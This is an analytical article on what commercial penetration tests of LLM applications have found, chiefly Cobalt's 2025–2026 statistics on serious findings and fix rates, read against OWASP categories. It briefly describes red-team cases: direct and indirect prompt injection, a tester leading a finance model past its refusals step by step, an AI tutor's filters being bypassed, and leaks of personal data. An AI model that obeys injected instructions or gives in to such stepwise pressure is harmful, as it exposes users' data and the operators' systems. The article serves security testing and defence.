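# What commercial penetration tests of LLM applications have found: severity, fix rates and how far to trust the figures

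## How a paid security test becomes a statistic

A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The system's owner hires testers, agrees with them on what they may attack and for how long, and receives a written list of the weaknesses they found. Owners buy these tests to find weaknesses before criminals exploit them, and because auditors and regulators ask for them. The larger testing firms keep records of thousands of tests, and some publish yearly statistics on how many weaknesses the testers found, how severe they were, and how many the owners fixed.

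Since 2025 several firms have counted their findings for large language model (LLM) applications separately. An LLM is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers text with text. An LLM application is a software product that passes text from users or outside sources to such a model and uses the output. Examples include customer-service chatbots and fraud-detection systems in which a model reads transaction data. The firms with published figures include Cobalt, which sells pentests through an online platform; BreachLock, which has a similar business; the Australian security company CyberCX; and the risk consultancy Kroll. Broadly, they report that LLM applications do worse in testing than ordinary software. How far that holds depends on what the firms count, which depends first on how a client orders a test.

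### From the order to the record

The client and the firm first settle the scope. Under Cobalt's *Pentest Process*, the client maps the parts of its software that an attacker could reach, creates accounts for the testers and warns its staff. Cobalt then picks testers whose skills suit the software's technology.

Testing an LLM application also requires deciding how much of the product around the model to test. HackerOne's competing service, *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, is available as a standalone test or as an add-on to another test, meant for products in which the AI features are secondary. Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* has three levels, one of which concentrates on prompt injection, which means feeding a language model instructions that the application's makers never meant it to follow. One client's "LLM test" can therefore cover the website, database and chatbot together, while another's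 covers only the chat box. This affects the statistics because testers record weaknesses only in the parts they examine.

The testing itself then takes days. In Cobalt's *AI and LLM Pentest*, testers first find out where text can enter the application, what the application does with the model's answers, and which other systems and outside suppliers it relies on. They then feed the model hostile input. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, from another security consultancy, follows much the same order and also covers the training data and reference documents behind the model. Much of this work is manual. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes a financial analysis tool whose model refused direct requests for restricted data. The tester got past the refusals by leading the model there through intermediate steps, and a less patient tester might have recorded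 no finding.

The testers write up each weakness as a finding. On Cobalt's platform, a finding has a provisional severity rating until testers confirm that the weakness is real. According to Cobalt's *Finding States*, the final rating depends on how likely an attack is and how much it would hurt the business. Findings rated high or critical are called serious (CyberCX calls them "severe"). The client then receives a report, which at Cobalt contains an executive summary, the methods, a summary of the findings and recommendations.

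According to Cobalt's *Remediate Findings*, the client can then either fix the weakness and submit it for a retest or mark it as an accepted risk and leave it alone. The finding becomes "Fixed" if the tester can't reproduce the weakness in the retest, and goes back to "Pending Fix" if they can.

The platform stores each finding with a short code for its state. Cobalt's *Findings*, a reference page for programmers, lists codes including "valid_fix" for a repair that a tester has confirmed, "wont_fix" for an accepted risk, and "carried_over" for a finding brought forward from a previous test. A yearly statistic is essentially a count of records like these on the day someone runs the query.

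A test or finding can be recorded as closed, resolved or fixed without a confirmed repair. Under the rules in Cobalt's *Pentest States*, a test can close once the client has either fixed or accepted every finding. An older edition of Cobalt's *Finding States* grouped three different states under "resolved", and a firm that counted accepted risks as resolved would report a higher fix rate without making any more repairs. Cobalt's 2025 LLM report seems not to count them, since it treats risk acceptance as a reason why findings stay unresolved. "Fixed" on Cobalt's platform means that a tester has observed the repair, whereas in Cyver's *Finding Status*, a guide to a similar platform, it covers findings that the client's own developers have marked as repaired without asking for a retest.

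Repeat findings cause a smaller problem. According to Cobalt's user guide *Findings*, the platform links entries when the same issue turns up in more than one test. A tally that ignored those links would count an unfixed weakness again each time a new test found it.

### The four measures

From such records the firms compute four numbers:

- Serious share = serious findings ÷ all findings
- Serious-test rate = tests with at least one serious finding ÷ all tests
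- Fix rate = findings on record as resolved on the day of the count ÷ all findings
- Time to resolve = the median or mean number of days from report to fix, over fixed findings only

Firms often calculate the fix rate and the time to resolve for serious findings only, which reduces both the numerator and the denominator of the fix rate.

In an invented example, a test of an ordinary web application produces 10 findings, 1 of them high severity, and a test of an LLM application produces 3 findings, also with 1 high. The serious share is 10% for the web test and 33% for the LLM test. Each product has exactly one serious flaw, and the serious-test rate (the share of tests with at least one serious finding) is 100% for both. It would still be true to report that findings in the LLM test were more than three times as likely to be serious. Repeating both tests a hundred times with the same results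 would give 100 serious findings among 1,000 for the web applications and 100 among 300 for the LLM applications, so the sample would be larger but the percentages would not change.

The difference is in the number of minor findings, nine against two. An LLM test might yield fewer of them because testers who spend their time on a chat box will not note the missing browser settings and outdated libraries that an ordinary web report lists at the end. LLM applications might also just have fewer minor flaws. The serious share is the same under both explanations, so it cannot distinguish between them. The share can also hide a real difference. If web tests averaged 20 findings with 2 serious, and LLM tests averaged 10 findings with 1 serious, both shares would be 10% although the web applications had twice as many serious flaws.

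The serious-test rate excludes minor findings, which makes it the fairer measure for comparing LLM applications with web applications. But a test with six serious findings counts the same as a test with one, and the rate rises with testing effort. Suppose that testers have a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw on each day of work, independently of the other days. The chance that a test of *d* days contains at least one serious finding is then 1 − 0.95^*d*, which is 23% for a five-day test and 40% for a ten-day test of the same product. Serious-test rates are comparable only if the tests were of roughly the same length and breadth.

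The fix rate depends on how recent the tests are. If clients repair every finding exactly 90 days after the report, and their tests fall evenly over the 360 days before the count, the fix rate is 75%. If all the tests fall in the last 180 days, it is 50%, even though the clients repair findings just as quickly. LLM testing is new, so its findings are probably more recent on average than web findings, and that alone would lower its fix rate somewhat.

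Time to resolve is the oddest of the four measures because it leaves out every finding that nobody has fixed. Suppose a test finds ten serious problems and the client fixes two of them, after 5 and 15 days. The mean is 10 days, regardless of what happens to the other eight. If the client then fixes a difficult third one after 300 days, the mean rises to 107 days, so the figure gets worse even though the client has fixed more. The median is steadier, rising from 10 days to 15. Cobalt's LLM figures for 2025 combine a short time to resolve with a low fix rate, and Cobalt calls the speed "perhaps misleading" because clients may be quicker to fix the straightforward problems.

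### The flaws behind the counts

Some findings in LLM tests are conventional flaws that have nothing to do with language models and that testers were reporting long before chatbots. One of the best known is SQL injection. Most web applications keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands written in SQL. If the application pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and so read or change other people's data. In stored cross-site scripting, or stored XSS, an attacker leaves a script where the application will save and display it, such as a comment field, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Both flaws have well-established remedies but are still common, and SQL injection was the most frequent finding in Cobalt's 2024 LLM tests.

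Most testing firms describe flaws specific to language models using terms from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. LLMs are vulnerable to it because they "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other" (OWASP, 2023). In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, or a CV with a hidden line telling the model to praise the candidate. Cobalt's 2025 report describes a mild direct injection in which testers bypassed the content filters of an AI tutor and got it to produce material unsuitable for its students' age.

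Insecure output handling occurs when an application passes the model's answer to another component without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which uses the flaw's newer name, describes how this can cause conventional security flaws. If a browser runs a script the model produced, the result is cross-site scripting. If a database executes a query the model wrote, with no safeguard in between, the result can be SQL injection. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user, which means not trusting it.

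Excessive agency means that a developer has given a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, so a model that is tricked or makes a mistake can delete documents or fetch records it shouldn't access. Cobalt put the financial analysis tool, whose model gave in step by step, in this category. Sensitive information disclosure means that the application reveals confidential data. In another Cobalt case, a fraud-detection model revealed snippets of personal data and the names of the database tables that held customer accounts.

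These categories overlap. Cobalt labelled the fraud-detection case as both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. A tester who finds that a chatbot's unchecked queries reach the database could reasonably record "SQL injection", a conventional flaw, or "insecure output handling", an LLM flaw, and Cobalt's chart of common findings has a separate bar for each. The proportion of findings that appear specific to AI therefore depends partly on which labels testers tend to choose.

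### A checklist that keeps changing

Most of the names for LLM vulnerabilities come from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Cobalt bases its test method on and TrustedSec also uses. Nearly 500 experts contributed to the original list in 2023. They wrote up 43 threats and narrowed them to ten by voting. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, version 1.1 that October, and the "2025" edition in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). The next edition, published on 3 August 2026, has new rankings and draws on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

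The 2025 edition replaced denial of service with unbounded consumption, which also covers runaway costs, and added categories for system prompt leakage and for vector and embedding weaknesses (OWASP, 2024). A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives the model, and embeddings are the numerical form in which many applications store documents for the model to search. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but moved eight of them and renamed one. The table gives each category's rank in the three editions, with the 2026 order taken from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

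| Category | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Training data poisoning; from 2025, data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model denial of service; from 2025, unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Overreliance; from 2025, misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
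| System prompt leakage; from 2026, hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Insecure output handling; from 2025, improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

A rank on this list is a judgement about danger, not a measure of frequency. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten in OWASP's own incident data. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is hard to check from outside. The experts' vote matched the incident record better for other categories. In OWASP (2026), the press release for the new edition, a co-founder of the security company Zenity singled out excessive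 agency as the clearest match. Improper output handling, now in last place, was the second most common finding in Cobalt's LLM tests of 2024.

The name changes don't affect the four measures, which depend only on severity, tests and dates, but they distort comparisons by type of flaw. In 2023, OWASP's examples of prompt injection included an attacker getting the model to recite its system prompt. Suppose a firm's testers file 20 prompt injections in one year, 5 of them of this kind, and find the same 20 flaws the next year, when they use the 2025 list. They now file 15 prompt injections and 5 system prompt leaks, so the yearly report shows a 25% fall in prompt injection. When they switch to the 2026 list, the 5 leaks move again, to hidden context exposure, which also covers other background material that an attacker can read back. OWASP dropped model theft as a category in 2025, but unbounded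 consumption, as Infosecurity Magazine defines it, now covers attackers who clone a model through heavy use.

The numbering is also unreliable, because OWASP labels each entry with its rank and the ranks change between editions. "LLM06" has meant sensitive information disclosure, then excessive agency, then unbounded consumption. Cobalt's 2025 report mixes editions. Its chart of findings uses 2023 names such as "overreliance", while its case studies use 2025 codes, except for one labelled "LLM04:2024". OWASP never issued a 2024 edition. The label evidently means version 1.1 of October 2023, which HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* also dates to 2024. Since December 2025 OWASP has also had a separate list for autonomous agents, with codes that begin "ASI", so a flaw in an agent may no longer be classified under the LLM list. Someone with the individual findings could regroup them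 all under one edition, but the public gets only percentages by category, which aren't detailed enough to regroup.

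## Cobalt's 2025 reports: the first large comparison

In 2025 Cobalt published two reports that give LLM results alongside results from a large number of ordinary tests. The *State of Pentesting Report 2025*, the seventh in a yearly series, came out in April and covers every kind of test the firm sells. The *State of LLM Security Report 2025* came out on 24 June and gives more detail on the LLM results from the same data.

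### Where the data came from

Both reports use records from Cobalt's platform. Cobalt exported metadata about its pentests, removed details that would identify clients, and gave the rest to the Cyentia Institute, a security data research company. Cobalt's April press release, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes the procedure. The summary page for the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports more than 16,000 pentests of over 2,700 organisations, each of which found at least one reportable issue. Cyentia calls its analysis independent, but its analysts had only metadata. They could check the arithmetic but had little means of checking whether testers had rated or labelled findings correctly.

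Cobalt dates the oldest tests to 2017 in the LLM report and to 2015 in *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). The discrepancy hardly affects the LLM results, because the firm only began testing LLM applications in 2022. A bigger problem is that Cobalt doesn't give the number of LLM tests. The LLM report's note on methods mentions "a specific subset of LLM application tests" without saying how many, and Cyentia's summary doesn't give a figure either.

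Separately, Emerald Research surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners in early 2025. Their answers can't be matched to the test records, so the survey shows the beliefs of security staff in general rather than those of the tested products' owners. In the survey, 72% named attacks related to generative AI as a top risk, and 66% said their organisations regularly tested their generative AI products. The breakdowns by industry are much less reliable. For education, Cobalt quotes four percentages, 100%, 33%, 100% and 67%, which are consistent with only three respondents. Cobalt still suggests that the sector tests so little because its security teams may be more comfortable with experimentation.

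### The results against the baseline

Cobalt counts a finding as serious in these reports if the tester rated both its likelihood and its impact high or very high, according to *State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), the company's answers to questions from a webinar audience. The table compares the LLM results with those for all of Cobalt's tests.

| Measure | LLM tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Serious share | 32% | 13% |
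| Fix rate for serious findings | 21% | 69% |
| Time to resolve serious findings | 19 days | 37 days (2024) |

LLM tests had the highest serious share (32%) and the lowest fix rate of any type of test. Cobalt did not publish a serious-test rate in the LLM report, although its April press release describes the 32% as a share of tests. A year later, the serious share was again 32% and the fix rate had risen to 38%, according to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026).

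The right-hand column pools web applications, mobile apps, networks, cloud systems, programming interfaces (APIs) and the LLM tests themselves, so it is not a web baseline. Web tests alone would be the natural comparison, because an LLM application is usually a web application with a model inside it, but neither the LLM report nor Cyentia's summary gives a serious share for them. Cobalt states that LLM tests had the highest share of all, which implies only that the share for web tests is below 32%.

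SecurityCareers.help's *Beyond the Scan*, a careers website's summary of the full April report, gives second-hand fix rates for serious findings of 73.5% in web tests and 75.5% in API tests. The API figure agrees with SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), which reports "more than 75%" for APIs and 68% for cloud systems. Using the all-tests baseline therefore slightly understates how far the fix rate for LLM applications falls below the rates for web and API tests.

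The comparison also mixes periods, because the 13% and the 69% pool about ten years of tests, while the LLM tests all date from 2022 or later. Cobalt reports that the serious share across all tests fell from 20% to 11% over the decade. A baseline from the same years as the LLM tests would probably be nearer 11%, which would make the LLM share closer to three times the baseline than two and a half.

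Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* reports that the fix rate for serious findings, by contrast, rose from 27% in 2017 to 55% in 2021 and has stayed around 55% since. Cobalt describes this as the rate for each calendar year, so it presumably leaves out many repairs that clients made later. Clients had less time to make late repairs for LLM findings than for most others, so 55% may be a fairer comparison than 69%.

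The LLM findings are probably not recent enough to explain the whole gap. SecurityCareers.help gives the half-life of serious findings, the time clients took to fix half of them, as 104 days. If clients fixed LLM findings at the same pace and at a constant rate, the fixed share after *t* days would be 1 − 2^(−*t*/104), which reaches 21% after 35 days. For age alone to explain the gap, the typical serious LLM finding would have to be about five weeks old on the day of the export. That is hard to believe of a set that goes back to 2022, even if most of the tests were recent.

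The 19-day repair time is the least certain of the three LLM figures. Cobalt calls it a mean in the LLM report, but the download page for Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) expands the same abbreviation, MTTR, as "median time to resolve" and uses it for the 37-day figure. The 19 days are probably a median too. If they are a mean, LLM repairs were even faster by comparison than they look. The 37-day figure covers only 2024, and the median for serious findings over all years was 50 days, according to SecurityCareers.help. By either measure, clients who repaired serious LLM flaws did so faster than usual, but they repaired only about a fifth of them.

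### What the testers found

Cobalt published the seven most common findings in its LLM tests for 2024, counting all severities. The last column of the table, which is not from Cobalt, gives the number of findings behind each percentage if there were 165 in all.

| Finding | Share of findings | Count out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | 32 |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 24 |
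| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 19 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | 16 |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | 9 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 7 |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | 4 |

The smallest total that could produce all seven percentages is 165. With 164 findings, for example, no whole number of them makes 4.2%. Some larger totals also work, including 330 and 454. But if the real total were in the thousands, the chance of a number as small as 165 reproducing all seven figures to one decimal place would be well under one in a thousand. Cobalt's 2024 LLM tests therefore most likely produced 165 findings.

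That would mean very few tests. The median across all Cobalt's tests is six findings per test, according to SecurityCareers.help. At that rate, 165 findings would come from about 28 tests, and at three per test they would come from 55. Cobalt conducts over 5,000 pentests a year, so LLM tests would have been around one in a hundred, or fewer. The 16,000 tests cited in the reports are the baseline, not the LLM sample.

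The comparison still has some value despite the small numbers. If the 32% serious share held for 2024, about 53 of the 165 findings were serious, and if clients fixed 21% of those, they fixed 11. The usual 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points on the first rate and 11 on the second, far too small to close the gaps to 13% and 69%. The true margins are wider, because findings from the same client tend to be fixed or left unfixed together. A single client that shelved a report with ten serious findings would lower the fix rate noticeably. The published rates also cover 2022 to early 2025, so they include somewhat more than 165 findings. Still, the average of 19 days could well come from only a dozen or two repairs.

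SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, the two conventional flaws in the table, together make up 29% of the findings. The five LLM categories make up 38%, and the remaining third falls outside the table's seven categories. It surprised people that SQL injection, a database flaw, ranked first in tests of AI products, so Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, singled it out in Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*. He attributed the result to teams neglecting basic security practice in the rush to ship AI features. He also told SC Media that many of the findings were "legacy vulnerabilities in the application".

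Cobalt also suggests a second reading of these numbers in the LLM report, which is that an attacker may use prompt injection to reach and exploit an older weakness behind the model. A percentage for "SQL injection" covers both this case and an ordinary flaw in a search box next to the chatbot. Only the first results from adding a model to the product, and Cobalt published nothing that would separate the two.

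Testers tend to rate SQL injection high, so it could account for much of the headline figure. Cobalt did not break severity down by type of flaw in the LLM report. If every SQL injection in the table was serious, these flaws account for 19 of the 32 percentage points, or about three-fifths of all serious findings. Adding stored cross-site scripting, on the same assumption, brings the total to 29 points. These are upper limits, and the real contribution is surely smaller, but conventional flaws could still have made up most of the serious findings in Cobalt's LLM tests.

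It would also be hard to reconcile with the fix rate. Developers can prevent SQL injection without help from a model's maker. With 32 serious SQL injections and only 11 repairs in total, clients would have left at least 21 of them open. Either the testers rated many of these flaws below high, or clients ignored problems they could have solved themselves.

The most common findings in web and API tests are server misconfigurations, such as default settings and missing patches, at 28.4%, followed by missing access control at 19.2%, according to SecurityCareers.help. Neither is among the seven listed for LLM tests. Misconfigurations are often minor, so their scarcity alone would raise the share of serious findings. If all of them were minor, removing them from the count would raise that share from 13% to 13 ÷ (100 − 28.4), or about 18%, using the all-tests share as a stand-in for web tests. That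 covers about a quarter of the gap between 13% and 32%.

SecurityCareers.help also reports, without giving a number, that Cobalt's AI tests found more vulnerabilities than any other type of test. If this means more findings per test, a shortage of minor findings can't be the main reason the serious share is high. The website's account of the LLM tests deserves some caution, however, because it assigns the percentages in the table to different categories, with insecure output handling at 19.4% and prompt injection at 9.7%, and leaves out SQL injection. Cobalt's own text and Ollmann's article both agree with the chart, so the website is probably wrong.

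The mix of findings changes quickly from year to year. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2024* lists three flaws that came up regularly in tests of AI tools (prompt injection, model denial of service and prompt leaking) but gives no rates. Most of the AI tests in 2023 were of software products with chatbots, according to the same report. In the next year's edition SQL injection ranked first, though with 32 found in the year, a few badly built applications with several vulnerable input fields each could have decided the order. By the 2026 edition, prompt injection had reached 37.6% of LLM findings, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

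### The client cases

The LLM report describes four anonymised cases, three from financial technology companies and one from an educational software company. Cobalt uses them to argue that finding LLM flaws takes human creativity, so they are illustrations rather than a sample. None involves SQL injection or stored cross-site scripting, and none has a severity rating.

The AI tutor's unsuitable answers included discussions of human reproduction. Cobalt classes this as a problem of AI safety, meaning how the model behaves, rather than system security. Ordinary web tests have no equivalent, because a web page doesn't generate unsuitable content in response to a cleverly phrased request. Findings from LLM tests therefore include a kind of flaw that the baseline can't contain. Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, filters on the model's answers and a more robust system prompt.

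Two cases concern a fraud-detection application, possibly the same one. In one, the model gave away personal data, and the fix was to limit it to the data fields it needed and restrict its output. In the other, the testers steadily increased the number and complexity of requests until the model became very slow or unavailable for legitimate users. If the company paid its model supplier by usage, an attacker could have run up a large bill the same way. The fix was mostly rate limiting, a cap on how many requests each user can make in a given time, which web developers have used for years.

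In the last case, where a patient tester got past the defenses of the financial analysis tool's model, Cobalt recommended redesigning how users interact with the model and narrowing its permissions for each tool it can call. This is more work than adding a rate limit. But clients could apply the remedies in all four cases themselves, without a supplier changing its model. Cobalt nonetheless lists dependence on model suppliers among its main reasons for the low fix rate.

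### The industry chart

A chart in the LLM report headed "Industry differences in serious LLM vulnerabilities" gives the share of findings rated serious in each of 13 industries, from 8% in entertainment to 19.5% in transportation. Despite its heading, the chart does not describe LLM applications.

If the bars showed the serious share of LLM findings in each industry, the overall share could be at most 19.5%, the highest bar, because it is a weighted average of the industry shares. Cobalt reports 32%. To make up the difference, clients from industries not on the chart would have to supply at least 15% of all LLM findings, even if every one of those findings was serious.

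The bars in the "LLM" chart fit Cobalt's figures for all tests much better, with values on both sides of the all-tests average of 13%. Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the serious share of findings across all healthcare pentests at 13.3%, the sixth-lowest of 13 industries. Healthcare has the same share and rank in the "LLM" chart. Financial services are at 11.2% in the chart, and Cobalt gives 11% for financial companies across all its tests. Cobalt names the April report as the chart's source, and evidently reused the chart under the wrong heading.

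The chart's industry labels also don't match the paragraph above it. In that paragraph, Cobalt puts administrative services first with 19.5%, followed by transportation with 19.0%, hospitality with 18.5% and manufacturing with 18.1%. The chart has no bar for administrative services, and it shows transportation at 19.5%, hospitality at 19.0% and manufacturing at 18.5%. Someone seems to have dropped the administrative services label and moved the others up.

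Help Net Security's *We know GenAI is risky, so why aren't we fixing its flaws?* repeated the error. It introduced the figures with the words "Pentest data reveals industry divide in LLM security" and listed the same sectors as better and worse. Cobalt itself used the figures in the LLM report to comment on individual sectors. For instance, it set education's 17.6% beside survey answers from what may have been three people. The LLM report contains no breakdown of LLM findings by industry.

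## Cobalt's 2026 reports: the same ratio, a different mix

Cobalt published its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* in April, again with the Cyentia Institute as analyst. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), which focuses on AI, was out by June. Both reports combine five years of test records with a new survey of about 450 security leaders and practitioners.

Cyentia counts more than 16,500 pentests at nearly 3,000 organisations, but Cobalt's April press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, gives 2,700 organisations, the same as the year before. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Ollmann, mentions over 1,500 customers in the company's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). The discrepancy doesn't affect the LLM percentages, but none of these publications gives the number of LLM tests, which matters more.

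The table compares the main 2026 results with those of 2025. Cobalt now says "high risk" where it used to say "serious". The 2025 API rate comes second-hand from SecurityCareers.help.

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious share, LLM tests | 32% | 32% |
| Serious share, all tests | 13% | 12% |
| Fix rate for serious findings, LLM tests | 21% | 38.4% |
| Fix rate for serious findings, API tests | 75.5% | 77.3% |
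| Time to resolve serious findings, LLM tests | 19 days | 36 days |

LLM tests still have the lowest fix rate of any test type, but the gap with API tests shrank from about 54 percentage points to 39. Cobalt says clients leave two serious LLM flaws open for every one they fix, though with 38.4% fixed and 61.6% open, the ratio is 1.6 to one. Cobalt also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its serious findings, but that rate is calculated per organisation, while the 38.4% is calculated from findings pooled across clients.

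Cobalt's blog reports the 36 days as a median, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) reports it as a mean, the same inconsistency as in 2025. Either way, LLM fixes no longer look unusually quick, since the median organisation takes 39 days to fix its serious findings, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). Cobalt interprets the slowdown as a sign that clients have started fixing the harder flaws.

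Ollmann prefers the half-life to the time to resolve because the Cyentia Institute's half-life calculation also counts findings that are still open. Cobalt gives half-lives for its fastest clients (10 days), its slowest (249 days) and ten industries. Its public summaries give none for LLM findings, where the measure would be most useful.

### Did the ratio hold?

Cobalt emphasizes the repeated 32%. It says LLM tests produce serious findings at 2.7 times the normal rate, a ratio that "has held stubbornly steady for two consecutive years". Its announcement for the webinar *Inside the 2.7x Problem* describes the ratio as "unchanged across two years of pentest data".

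The ratio did change, and only the 32% stayed the same. The 2025 ratio was 32 ÷ 13, or about 2.5, which is the figure the Cyentia Institute published at the time. Rounding can't account for the difference, because the rounded 2025 percentages allow a ratio of at most 32.5 ÷ 12.5, or 2.6.

The baseline fell by a point, at least partly because Cyentia analysed ten years of tests for the 2025 report and five for the 2026 one. Serious findings were more common in the early years, so leaving those years out lowers the baseline and raises the ratio even if the software has become no more or less secure.

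Cobalt also overstates the comparison. It gives 12% as the rate "across every other asset class" on the download page for the *Pulse Report*, and says in the webinar announcement that LLM applications have 2.7 times the rate of "any other asset type". As in 2025, the baseline is an average over all pentests, and some types of test probably have a higher rate than that average.

### How much of the data is new

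Cobalt hasn't said when the five years of data in its 2026 report begin and end. Since the report came out in April 2026, they probably run from about the start of 2021 to the end of 2025 or slightly later. The data in the 2025 report ended in early 2025, and Cobalt only started testing LLM applications in 2022. The 2026 LLM figures should therefore include every LLM test behind the 2025 figures, plus about one more year of tests.

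Most of the baseline is old as well. *State of Pentesting in Financial Services and Insurance Industries* (Cobalt, 2026) says Cobalt runs about 5,000 pentests a year. Subtracting one year's tests from 16,500 leaves 11,500, so around 70% of the tests behind the 12% had already counted towards the 13%. Earlier editions give a similar estimate. *State of Pentesting 2023* (Cobalt, 2023) used 3,100 tests, and *The State of Pentesting Report 2024* (Cobalt, 2024) used over 4,000. If each edition covered one year, these and the roughly 5,000 tests of 2024 make about 12,000 tests that count towards both percentages, or 73% of the 16,500.

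This makes the repeated ratio weaker confirmation, though not worthless. If half of the LLM findings in the 2026 data were old, the new half must also have had a serious share near 32%, because the old half and the combined set both had 32%. Allowing for rounding in both percentages, the new half's share was between 30.5% and 33.5%. If it had been 20%, the combined figure would have dropped to 26%. So the newest year of tests did look like the earlier ones in this respect. But that is only one additional year, whereas Cobalt's wording suggests two separate measurements that agree.

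An extra year of tests also can't remove an error that recurs every year. If Cobalt's testers tend to rate LLM flaws higher than comparable web flaws, they presumably did so in both 2023 and 2025, which alone would have kept the share steady. Cobalt says the consistency "proves this isn't just a first-year artifact of novelty or inexperience", but the 2025 figure already pooled about three years of LLM tests.

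The overlap makes the rise in the fix rate harder to interpret, because the old serious findings are still in the count and clients have had another year to fix them. If serious findings are also split evenly between old and new, the 38.4% total could arise in different ways. Clients may have fixed no more of the old findings, leaving those at 21%, and fixed about 56% of the new ones. Or they may have fixed only 21% of the new findings and raised the old ones to about 56%. The improvement is real in both cases, but in the first, clients are handling new LLM flaws much better than before, and in the second, they are clearing a backlog. Cobalt has published nothing that would show which happened. Even 56% is well below the 77.3% for APIs.

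### The 2026 findings by type

In *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, Joe Brinkley, who runs security research at Cobalt, gives the frequency of six types of LLM finding and the share of each that is serious. The last three columns of the table and the entire bottom row are calculated from Brinkley's percentages and the overall 32%.

| Finding | Share of findings | Serious share | Count out of 402 | Of which serious | Points of the 32% |
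|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 151 | 52 | 12.9 |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 41 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% | 25 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 16 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 41.5% | about 32% | 167 | about 53 | 13.2 |

The smallest total that produces all ten of Brinkley's percentages is 402 findings, and the next is 803. As with the 165 findings of 2024, a total this small is very unlikely to fit by chance, so the table almost certainly describes 402 findings. It is unclear whether the 0.5% for plugin design and model theft applies to each or to both together, but the difference is only two findings.

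The webinar announcement promises findings "from thousands of AI and LLM application pentests", but the 402 findings in this table can't come from that many. At Cobalt's median of six findings per test, they would come from 67 tests, and even at one finding per test, from only 402. The "thousands" may refer to pentests of all kinds.

Brinkley sorts the types into quadrants by frequency and severity. Prompt injection is clearly the most frequent, more than three times as common as any other listed type. The severity ranking is much less certain. Brinkley counts sensitive information disclosure as severe, with 28% of findings rated serious, and insecure output handling as less severe, with 24.4%, but rating two more output-handling findings serious would have raised that share to 29%. Excessive agency has the highest serious share of any type with more than a couple of findings, but that share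 comes from 6 serious findings out of 16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 61%. Brinkley calls insecure plugin design and model theft "catastrophic when they land", a verdict that seems to be based on one type with two findings, one of them rated serious.

### Taking prompt injection out

Prompt injection is an obvious candidate to explain the high share of serious findings in LLM tests, because it is very common there and cannot occur in software without a model. It makes up 37.6% of LLM findings, and 34.4% of those are serious, so it contributes about 13 of the 32 percentage points (0.376 × 0.344), or two-fifths of all serious LLM findings.

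Removing prompt injection changes the serious share little, however. The other findings make up 62.4% of the total and contribute the remaining 19.1 points of the serious share, so about 31% of them are serious (19.1 ÷ 62.4), more than two and a half times the 12% baseline. If the prompt injections stayed in but testers had rated them serious only as often as the average Cobalt finding, they would contribute 4.5 points and the total would be about 24%, still twice the baseline.

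No other listed type explains the high share of serious findings either. Even the mildest, insecure output handling, has at least double the average share. Something seems to raise the share across LLM tests in general. The applications may be worse built, the testers may rate them more strictly, or the reports may contain fewer of the minor findings common in ordinary web reports. A table of types can't distinguish between these explanations.

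The subtraction works only if the table and the 32% cover the same tests, which is doubtful. In 2025 Cobalt's chart of common findings covered 2024 alone, while the 32% covered tests back to 2022, and Brinkley's table may likewise cover a single year. The fix rate is another reason for doubt. If 32% of the 402 findings were serious, there were 127 to 130 serious findings, and fixing a whole number of them cannot give a rate of 38.4%. Unless Cobalt leaves some findings out of the calculation, the fix rate must come from a different set, probably a larger one.

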